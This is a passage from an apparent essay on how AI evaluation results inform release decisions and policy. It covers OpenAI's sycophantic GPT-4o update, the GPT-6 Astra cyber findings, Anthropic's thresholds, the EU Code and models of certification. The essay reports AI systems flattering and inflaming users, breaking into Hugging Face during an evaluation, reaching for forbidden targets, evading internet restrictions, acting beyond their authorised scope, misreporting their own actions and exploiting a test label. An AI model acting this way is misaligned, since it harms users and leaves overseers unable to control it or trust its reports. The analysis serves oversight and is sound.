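With differences of this size, a domain needs more than 84 items before its own score predicts performance there better than the overall mean does. Fewer items are enough when the differences are larger. For example, 20 items per domain would easily reveal the gap between a model's scores of 90% in programming and 30% in medication.

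Readers also tend to focus on the most striking score in a profile, which is usually the one most affected by luck. With 20 items per domain, the lowest of the ten scores would average about 52%, while the true rate in that domain would average about 67%. A developer who tried to fix this "weakness" would probably see the score rise on the next test even if the fix did nothing.

Under Blackwell's theorem, extra detail can't make an ideal user's decisions worse, but it can worsen the decisions of a user who takes it at face value. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two models for one domain. The models' general levels vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, their domain-specific strengths vary by another 5, and each domain has 20 items. A buyer who compares only the scores in that domain picks the better model 69% of the time, compared with 72% for one who sees only the overall means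 and about 75% for one who has all the scores and combines them correctly.

The ideal buyer has to know how much the domains really differ, which is hard to judge from ten noisy scores. An evaluator with results from many earlier models can estimate that variation much better and publish the blended estimates. If the evaluator also states the weight, anyone can recover the raw scores, because the blended estimates have the same average. Readers can then do their own analysis or, if they are short of time, use the blended estimates as they are.

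Zhou and colleagues' results fit this pattern. A predictor using six of the 19 item features had a discrimination score of 0.81 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for one using all 19. On new benchmarks, the two scored 0.74 and 0.75. When the researchers added features in order of usefulness, predictions for unfamiliar material stopped improving after about eight. They suggest this may be due to overfitting, in which the predictor learns accidents of its training data. They argue that 16,000 items can support many dimensions, whereas a single odd question can distort the results of a 50-item test. But the items are unevenly spread over the dimensions. Only about 300 measure the understanding of other minds, and the researchers advise caution about that ability.

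Shrinkage can also hide a real weakness, because the blend assumes that no domain is very different from the rest. Suppose the true rate is 50% in medication and 70% in the other nine domains. With 20 items per domain, the blended estimate for medication would average about 65%, and its average squared error would be 227, compared with 125 for the raw score. A pharmacy that requires 60% would usually accept the model. If evaluators have a specific reason to expect a domain to be different, or if a failure there would be especially harmful, they should give it more items and report its score separately. With 500 medication items, the margin of error would be about 4 points, and the pharmacy could estimate the rate without the other domains.

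## How have thresholds and scores served real release decisions?

Developers seldom explain how they used test results to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have done so, at least in part, for four models. Both companies want their decisions to look sound, so their accounts are better evidence of what the decision-makers knew than of whether they chose well.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

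In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out what the company knew before the launch:

- Offline evaluations, which cover things like maths, coding and chat, generally looked good.
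- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI judged this from aggregate measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm by malicious users.
- Some of the experienced staff who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

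The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems. The company saw the decision as whether to withhold the update because of a few subjective remarks, and it chose to release. The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

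A finer breakdown of the offline scores would probably not have changed this decision, because OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The A/B test recorded how people reacted, but people often like being agreed with, so sycophancy could raise the score. A larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test partly measured whether the model had learned what it was trained to do. Someone reading the conversations behind the averages might have noticed the sycophancy, but only if they were looking for it.

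The testers' remarks were vague, but even a vague remark can change a release decision. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. If they report unease, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to 25%. A good A/B result doesn't change that probability if users like faulty and sound updates equally often. The developer should then delay the update if releasing a faulty one does more than three times as much damage as delaying a sound one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days of bad advice could do a lot of damage.

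OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and sometimes run an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before everyone else. An alpha phase would have suited the April update, because the testers' unease was arguably too weak to justify scrapping it but was a good reason to examine it more closely before release.

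### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling capabilities that could cause severe harm. It sets two levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them, without human help;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

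On 7 August 2026, a few weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI based this judgement on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Evaluators in an assessment like this may show that the model has the capability, become confident that it doesn't, or do neither. "Cannot rule out" means that the evidence doesn't settle whether the model has the capability. Ruling a capability out is harder than showing it, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or stopped too early. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound. To rule a capability out, evaluators have to judge how much better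 someone else could get the model to perform.

A yes/no verdict has to count unresolved cases as either yes or no, and the better choice depends on the action. Suppose strict security controls cost a developer 1 unit and prevent a loss of 50 if the model has the capability. The controls are worth having if the probability of the capability is above 2%. If cancelling the model costs 25 and prevents the same loss, it is worth doing only above 50%. At a probability of 30%, the developer should therefore impose the controls and keep the model. If one verdict decided both actions, a 2% cutoff would wrongly lead the developer to cancel the model, and a 50% cutoff would wrongly lead it to omit the controls.

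In August, OpenAI took precautions that are sensible even if the probability of danger is fairly low. It isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its reasoning, and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, but it did not cancel the model.

### From suspicion to a finding

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. The evidence for this varied in quality.

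Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI thinks this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead, so the score partly reflected memory. OpenAI assembled a new test set of 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while working on them it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

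The most direct evidence came from long attempts on real software. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it broke out of a widely used browser's protections and ran its own code. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. If an automatic grader had recorded only "success" for the first browser attack, the result would not have shown that protections were missing. Because the experts checked, they could rerun the test on the public version.

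An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. On its tests of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges.

The first definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes its own trials against one browser and one operating system. Irregular may also use "hardened" more strictly. Someone who had read only Irregular's results could reasonably have concluded that Astra fell short. The designation still seems reasonable, because OpenAI had more evidence than that and wrongly treating a Critical model as safe would probably do more harm than the opposite mistake. But to judge how likely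 Astra is to get through its defences, a company needs to know which targets resisted, and the label "Critical" doesn't include that.

### Releasing a model that reached the threshold

Two days later, OpenAI released Astra. Its framework allows it to release a Critical model if the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The capability finding therefore set the standard the safeguards had to meet, and OpenAI had to judge separately whether they met it.

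OpenAI restricted the model instead of withholding it. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses more requests, and monitors can stop an agent that seems to be doing something unauthorised.

To design restrictions like these, a developer needs to know which abilities are dangerous, which users need them and how often each safeguard fails. A developer can't learn any of this from a verdict on the model's capability. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's training, while Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance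 of succeeding at least once. This calculation shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone, but it doesn't estimate the risk from Astra, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also runs classifiers that block requests and bans some accounts.

The safeguards also had to cover harmful actions that no user had asked for. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the developer platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test with a similar temptation, in which Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but again it doesn't rule out the risk. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to say that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

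### Turning biology scores into a level

OpenAI also assessed whether Astra could help people make biological weapons. In this area, High means that a model could give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI compares scores on four tests with "indicative thresholds", which it bases on how well human experts do:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
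|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Repairing published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Repairing unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passes two of the thresholds on its unadjusted scores and three on its adjusted scores, and the difference comes from the tacit-knowledge test. If OpenAI asked each of the test's 60 questions once, Astra got 38 right and refused 16. Counting those refusals as wrong gives 63%, counting them as right gives 90%, and leaving them out gives 86%. The nonprofit SecureBio leaves refusals out when it reports its own tests of Astra.

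Counting refusals as successes makes sense for someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability, because it gives the highest score the model could have achieved. A laboratory that wants help with its protocols would prefer the unadjusted score, since a refusal is no use to it. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change this.

The Critical level covers help for experts developing new threats, or a model that can do the whole job without human help. To assess this, OpenAI used a version of Astra that it had trained not to refuse, so the adjustment is unnecessary. Astra missed the indicative thresholds on all four current tests. On predicting which altered viruses would assemble properly, for example, it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and set three of them with the help of a survey of 14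 outside experts, so a result close to a threshold should carry less weight than a clear miss, such as Astra's 0.45 against 0.75 on predicting whether coronaviruses can enter cells.

OpenAI also retired an older test after reading transcripts, which exposed a flaw that a table of scores would not have. The test asked which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without stating that exactly one would. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test environment that included the words "single_true".

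### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's equivalent policy is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, or RSP. Version 3, from February 2026, includes a table of capability thresholds at which Anthropic thinks the whole industry should strengthen its safeguards. When Anthropic introduced this version, it admitted that its earlier thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. Anthropic gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity", because its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily.

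Anthropic's practice has been to apply stricter safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model needs them. It did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), the company ran trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire bioweapons, along with expert red-teaming and tests of virology and DNA-screening evasion. It could not rule out that the model needed the stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, so it applied them.

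Anthropic's own choice depended little on whether the model had crossed the threshold or only might have, but the distinction matters more to outsiders. Anthropic says its uncertainty is a weak basis for asking the rest of the industry to act. A government may be willing to require expensive safeguards from every developer if a danger is established, but not if one company merely can't rule it out. A published verdict of "safeguards required" would not distinguish between these cases.

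Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The CB-2 finding relies on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly across the tests, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. So the finding depends partly on how the model fails, which a total score wouldn't show. It also matters whether a capable user could make up for those failures. If the model planned well but checked its plans badly, for instance, a team with one competent scientist might get around the problem.

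Comparing a new model with an old one saves effort, but small differences can add up. If each model can be 3 points better than the last and still count as similar, the fifth could be 12 points better than the first. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same thoroughly tested one, or with the threshold itself. Anthropic did run its own tests on Opus 5.5, so its finding doesn't depend on the comparison alone. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi found similar comparisons with Mythos 5 sensible for an earlier release. He was less happy with Anthropic's autonomy tests, which were already saturated, meaning that scores were too high to separate models, and he complained that the company was "going on vibes".

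The other findings for Opus 5.5 show how much information a single threshold can omit. Anthropic reports that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development. Speed-ups of 1.2 times and 1.9 times would both fit that description, but the larger one would be a much stronger reason for concern about the next model. For misalignment, by contrast, Anthropic uses grades. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cyber evaluations. It released models at both grades, so a pass/fail verdict would have hidden the change.

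Thresholds can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company policies, describes a new definition of CB-2. The old definition covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one depends on whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for new weapons and for automating AI research. These changes may be justified, but "CB-2 not reached" can mean different things before and after them. If the tests stay the same, their results remain comparable, and a reader who has those results can apply either definition.

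### Adjusting safeguards below the threshold

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it had already applied to its Fable models, and it reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026). Verified security professionals are due to get broader access, and biologists whose work the safeguards obstruct can apply to an exemption programme.

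To choose its safeguards, Anthropic had to know how often its classifiers block legitimate work and how often attackers get past them, and neither can be inferred from "CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false alarms. The company continued to block work that could be used for harm in fields such as virology and toxicology.

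For cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin for Opus 5.5, accepting more false alarms while it improves the classifiers. These adjustments probably affect users more than the choice between two capability levels. METR and Frontier Design, both outside evaluators, also tested the model before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

### The model OpenAI did not release

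On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The public evidence is thin and comes mostly from a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. In some tests, the model described its own actions inaccurately.

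Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. This improvement may be connected to the losses, since a model that tries harder to finish a job may also be less likely to stop and ask permission. In a weighted total, the gain in persistence could have cancelled out the losses. OpenAI evidently didn't let that happen, which is consistent with its promise after the GPT-4o episode to let behavioural problems block a launch.

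The public doesn't know how far the model fell short of the standard for release. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal*'s report didn't name. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how large the differences were and how many evaluations OpenAI ran. If two models were equally safe and OpenAI compared them on ten noisy evaluations, the new one would look worse on about five.

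It is also unclear what kind of rule OpenAI applied. Suppose the old model exceeded its authority in 2% of tasks and the new one in 3%. A developer that forbids any decline would reject the new model, while one with a fixed limit of 4% would accept it. Jain's remarks fit either a rule against decline or a stricter fixed limit. To predict whether OpenAI will release its next model, outsiders would need to know which rule it uses.

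A few days earlier, OpenAI had announced a separate decision to pause training and other work with its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI said that incident involved a different model. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that the company gave no new release date for GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What the EU's Code asks developers to define and report

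All four decisions relied on standards that the companies wrote themselves. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, largely leaves this arrangement in place but requires developers to justify their standards. Signing the code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though not the only one. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

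The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Each developer has to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached, or justify other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk. It must explain how it uses these tiers or criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that didn't bring out everything the model can do. This margin is the Code's main way of dealing with the rule-out problem. If a model might be more capable than its scores suggest, the developer has to act before the scores reach the threshold.

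The requirement for an unreached tier could be hard to apply to a model like Astra. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two levels, so once a model reaches it, the company needs a further tier or some other criterion to define how much more capability would be too much.

Under the Code, a developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, taking its safeguards into account. Otherwise it has to take appropriate measures, such as strengthening safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. The Code therefore allows the intermediate actions that OpenAI and Anthropic have used.

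Before putting a model on the market, the developer sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office. It has to include:

- the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests and got the model to do its best;
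- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, as well as any transcripts that were important to its understanding of a risk.

Five random samples will often reveal a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. If a model is sycophantic in a fifth of its conversations, five samples have a 67% chance of including at least one example. If a fault occurs in 1% of outputs, the chance is only 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it needs a reason to suspect that something is missing. Other readers may get much less. The Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and it lets them remove sensitive details.

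## When is it better to publish less detail?

Blackwell's theorem implies that an ideal reader never does worse with item-level results than with only a total score. The theorem assumes that both reports cover the same test of the same model, but developers who know how much detail an evaluator will publish may refuse the test, train for it or build a different model.

Publishing a test's questions can change how well the test works, because later models may be trained on the answers. A pass/fail verdict on an unseen test can then be more useful than complete results from a test that developers have trained their models for. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only compares reports of the same experiment.

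The theorem also assumes a reader who uses every detail correctly. Real readers can misread a noisy profile, but the evaluator can put a plain summary above it, so the risk of misreading is a weak reason to withhold the profile. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission considered replacing the exact figures on appliance labels with stars, but concluded from its own tests that consumers learned most from the exact expected energy cost. However, few benchmark scores are as easy to use in a decision as a dollar cost is in a purchase.

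### Certifiers that pass almost everyone

Certifiers, organisations that test products and publish a result, often reveal little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier with no competitors. In a class of markets, its best policy is to reveal only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the surplus.

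Suppose product quality is evenly spread from 0 to 100, sellers know their own quality, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If the certifier passes everyone except the very worst, buyers pay about 50 for a certified product and almost nothing for an uncertified one. Nearly every seller will then pay a fee of up to 50, although buyers learn almost nothing from the pass. If the certifier published exact scores, its most profitable fee would be 25, and only the better half of sellers would pay it. It would earn an average of 12.5 per seller instead of almost 50.

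This result depends on buyers having no other source of information, and Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation. Anyone with access to a released model can run a benchmark on it, which seems to allow plenty of competition in AI evaluation, but Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

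The basic model also takes quality as given, whereas AI developers can improve their products. In Albano and Lizzeri's model (*Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, 2001), sellers choose their quality. The certifier gives them a reason to improve, though quality stays lower than it would if buyers knew everything. The certifier's best policy can range from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure. An evaluator that depends on developers for fees or early access may still be tempted to give easy passes, but that would be a reason to distrust its verdicts rather than prefer them.

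### Grades that reward effort

Coarse grades can also encourage people to work harder. *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) studies students who care mainly about their rank in class.

For example, suppose a strong student scores 75 without working. If she works, she has an 80% chance of scoring 90 and a 20% chance of scoring 80. A weak student scores 50 without working and 65 with it. If the school publishes exact marks, the strong student always comes first, so neither can gain status by working. If it publishes only an A for 85 or more, a B for 60 to 84 and a C below that, the weak student can get a B by working, which ties with the strong student whenever the strong student misses an A. The strong student then has to work too, because otherwise both would always get a B. If they care enough about rank, both will work.

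Dubey and Geanakoplos proved that the best scheme with fixed cutoffs is always coarse when students' abilities differ greatly, and that it awards fewer As than there are top-quality students. For students of similar ability, whether coarse grades help depends on how effort changes the distribution of scores. In both cases, fixed cutoffs work better than grading on a curve if scores are independent.

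AI developers compete for rank on leaderboards, so some of this applies to them. A developer with weak safeguards might work harder to earn a grade it could reach than to raise a score that would still rank last. But developers can also raise a score by training on questions like those in the test, and a coarse grade may encourage this as much as real improvement. The leading developers are also probably too similar in ability for the strongest result to apply. Someone deciding whether to release a model today also needs to know how good it is, even if a less detailed report would motivate developers to build a better one next year.

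### Coarse grades that attract more developers

Harbaugh and Rasmusen give a reason for coarse grades that applies even to a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public. If certification is voluntary and costs something, mediocre candidates may choose not to take a test that would report their exact quality.

They assume that each candidate knows its own quality and benefits in proportion to the public's estimate of it. The certifier measures quality perfectly and wants to minimise the average squared error in the public's estimates. The table applies their formulas to quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, with costs on the same scale. Each cell gives the share of candidates certified and the typical error in the public's estimate (the square root of the average squared error). The last column shows an "honours" scheme, which publishes exact scores for the top candidates and only "pass"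 for those in a band below them.

| Cost of certification | Exact scores | Pass/fail | Honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80%, error 2.6 | 50%, error 14.4 | 90%, error 1.3 |
| 30 | 40%, error 13.4 | 50%, error 14.4 | 70%, error 6.7 |
| 40 | 20%, error 20.7 | 50%, error 14.4 | 60%, error 10.3 |

At a cost of 40, a candidate with a quality of 60 gains nothing from a test that publishes exact scores. Taking the test would leave it with 20 after the cost, while without certification the public would assume it had the uncertified average of 40. Under the honours scheme, the certifier publishes exact scores from 80 upwards and gives a "pass" to everyone between 40 and 80. The public then values a pass at 60 and an uncertified candidate at 20, so the gain from passing just covers the cost. The public learns less about candidates at 60 to 80 than exact scores would show, but those candidates would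 not have taken a test that published them.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen proved that, under these assumptions, the best scheme is always either pass/fail or honours, never exact scores for everyone. Pass/fail can be the better of the two when low quality is more common than high quality and certification is expensive.

Voluntary labels for environmental and social standards usually give less detail than mandatory ones. Of 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries, only five had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels had fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, but the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use and expected cost.

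This model fits independent AI evaluators fairly well, because they often need a developer's cooperation to test an AI model before release or without its safeguards. But it makes only a limited case for secrecy. If cooperating costs developers little compared with what they gain from a good result, the best scheme publishes nearly every score exactly. At a cost of 10 in the table, it would publish exact scores for 80% of AI models. The case for secrecy also doesn't apply when testing is compulsory, or when an evaluator can test a public AI model without asking. And the scheme minimises the average error over all AI models, whereas a safety authority cares most about the worst ones, which the scheme leaves uncertified.

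### A test designed to be passed

A developer who designs its own test can mislead an authority without hiding or falsifying any result. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. The numbers in their example also apply to an AI developer reporting test results to an authority.

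Suppose 30% of models are safe, and an authority approves a model if it is at least 50% confident that the model is safe. The authority approves nothing without a test, and approves the 30% that are safe if the test is perfect. But the developer gets the most approvals from a test that passes every safe model and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, 30 safe and 30 unsafe ones pass, so each model that passes is 50% likely to be safe and the authority approves all 60.

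The authority knows how the test works and updates its beliefs correctly, but it still gains nothing. It wrongly approves 30 unsafe models instead of wrongly withholding 30 safe ones, so it makes 70 correct decisions out of 100 with or without the test. The authority would prefer the perfect test, because the developer's test is a garbled version of it, but the developer chooses which test to run.

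A developer could create such a test just by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose testers look for a dangerous ability that safe models lack and that unsafe models show in about 8% of attempts. An unsafe model then has about a 3/7 chance of completing ten independent attempts without showing it.

| Attempts | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is safe | Models approved | Correct decisions |
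|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 40% | 0% | 70% |
| 10 | 43% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 30 | 8% | 84% | 36% | 94% |

Five attempts are too few to persuade the authority, and 30 catch more unsafe models than the developer wants. With ten attempts, the developer gets the most approvals and can truthfully say that it ran a test, reported every result and never saw the dangerous ability in an approved model.

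A developer gains from this kind of design if the authority wouldn't otherwise approve the model and a slight change in its confidence wouldn't change its decision. If 80% of models were safe, the authority would approve them all by default, so the developer would do best with no test or one that every model passes. Kamenica and Gentzkow also showed that, under the sender's best design, the reader is certain of the facts whenever it takes the action the sender likes least, so in the AI example every model that fails is unsafe. A low rate of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a test was designed to protect the public.

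The authority can respond by committing to a higher standard. If it refuses any model that is less than 90% likely to be safe, the developer's best test passes only about 5% of unsafe models, and the authority gets 97% of its decisions right. But it has to keep to this standard even when a model is 60% likely to be safe and approving it looks better than refusing it.

A second, independent test helps only if the developer can't plan around it. Suppose an authority's own test catches 20% of unsafe models and never fails a safe one. If the developer doesn't expect this test, the authority catches six of the 30 unsafe models that passed the developer's test. But if the developer expects it, it can make its own test lenient enough to pass 54% of unsafe models. After both tests, 60% of models again pass, and half of those are unsafe. An authority therefore benefits from keeping some test content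 secret from the developer, even if it publishes its methods in general terms.

Real developers have other motives, including a wish to avoid disasters, and they often know more about an AI model than the authority does. They may also test in private and publish only the good results, which the economic model in *Bayesian Persuasion* rules out. The paper shows what a biased test design can achieve even when all reporting is honest, but not that developers use one. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that there is a lot of room for game-theoretic modelling of AI evaluations, starting with economists' existing work on monitoring and testing. Economists built most of their models for courtrooms, schools and product labels, so the models show which problems could arise in AI evaluation but not how large those problems are.

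### Fixing the cutoff in advance

Another advantage of simple verdicts is that people can agree on what will count as a pass before anyone has a stake in the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a guide by practitioners at Pattern Labs, argues that evaluators should define thresholds when they design a test, not debate them during the evaluation. It recommends thresholds that are easy to measure, correspond closely to a real threat, and are clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed them.

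In one example, an authority worries that AI could help software developers at power plants and similar sites attack their own employers. One possible threshold, which is much easier to apply than "dangerous at hacking", is that a model can write malicious code and move through the network with a high probability of evading standard security software.

Without a fixed cutoff, people who want to release a model can lower the bar after they see its score. In the earlier example of a 100-item test with a pass mark of 80, a model whose true success rate is 78% passes about 37% of the time. If its developer can get the mark lowered to 76 whenever that would let the model pass, it passes about 73% of the time.

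A developer can still design a lenient test when the cutoff is fixed. The developer in the persuasion example chose ten attempts before it saw any results, and kept to the plan. The rule therefore has to cover the number of attempts, the tools, the test items and the pass mark, and someone with no stake in the launch should approve it.

An evaluator can fix the cutoff without discarding the scores, by writing down the rule, applying it, and publishing both the verdict and the score. Gekker and colleagues themselves want tests to measure ability within some margin of the threshold as well as at it, so that evaluators can track progress. Full results also help when the rule turns out to be bad, as when OpenAI found that a label in a protein test gave away part of the answer. The evaluator can then report the original verdict, the corrected one, and the reason for the change.

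### Different details for different readers

Some details could help people cause harm, whatever their effect on developers. Canada's AI safety institute addresses this in AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series of posts by government evaluators. It recommends maximum transparency by default, but suggests different levels of detail for three audiences:

| Audience | What evaluators should share |
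|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the results, with as little risk of misuse as possible |
| Trusted actors, such as governments and oversight bodies | More sensitive information, under suitable controls |
| The developer or system owner | Detailed findings, including weaknesses, so that it can improve the model |

At minimum, evaluators should state what the test was for, how they ran it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and any conflicts of interest. Uncertainty matters when comparing models. For example, a score of 83 out of 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better.

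The guidance advises withholding datasets that contain instructions for making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Evaluators can instead explain how they created and checked the dataset, and provide descriptive data and perhaps invented examples. They should also keep working jailbreaks out of public reports, because these would give attackers a step-by-step guide. The developer needs the jailbreaks to fix the model, but may train it to refuse only those prompts, so evaluators should retest with new attacks to check whether the fix worked.

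This division makes sense because readers face different decisions. A developer needs more than a "fail" result to repair a model, but a member of the public choosing a chatbot doesn't need a jailbreak that works on it. The drawback is that the public has to trust someone else to notice if a published summary misrepresents the full results. This is easier to accept if that person or organisation is independent of the developer, and if the public knows what the evaluator withheld and why.

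### Keeping questions out of training data

Developers may train later models on a published test, deliberately or by accident. This is called *contamination*. Evaluators can put distinctive markers called canary strings in their data to help detect it, but AAIMES Network warns that public information is generally difficult to keep out of training sets. It suggests holding back part of each benchmark and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts.

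Suppose a model's true success rate is 60%, but it has memorised half of 400 public questions. It would average 80% on the public questions and 60% on 100 private questions drawn from the same pool. This 20-point gap is almost four times its standard error, so an evaluator would probably notice it. If the model had memorised only one eighth of the public questions, the gap would be 5 points, which is smaller than its standard error. Detecting a 5-point gap reliably would take well over 1,000 questions of each kind.

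Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training. AAIMES Network therefore says that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce this risk substantially, although evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

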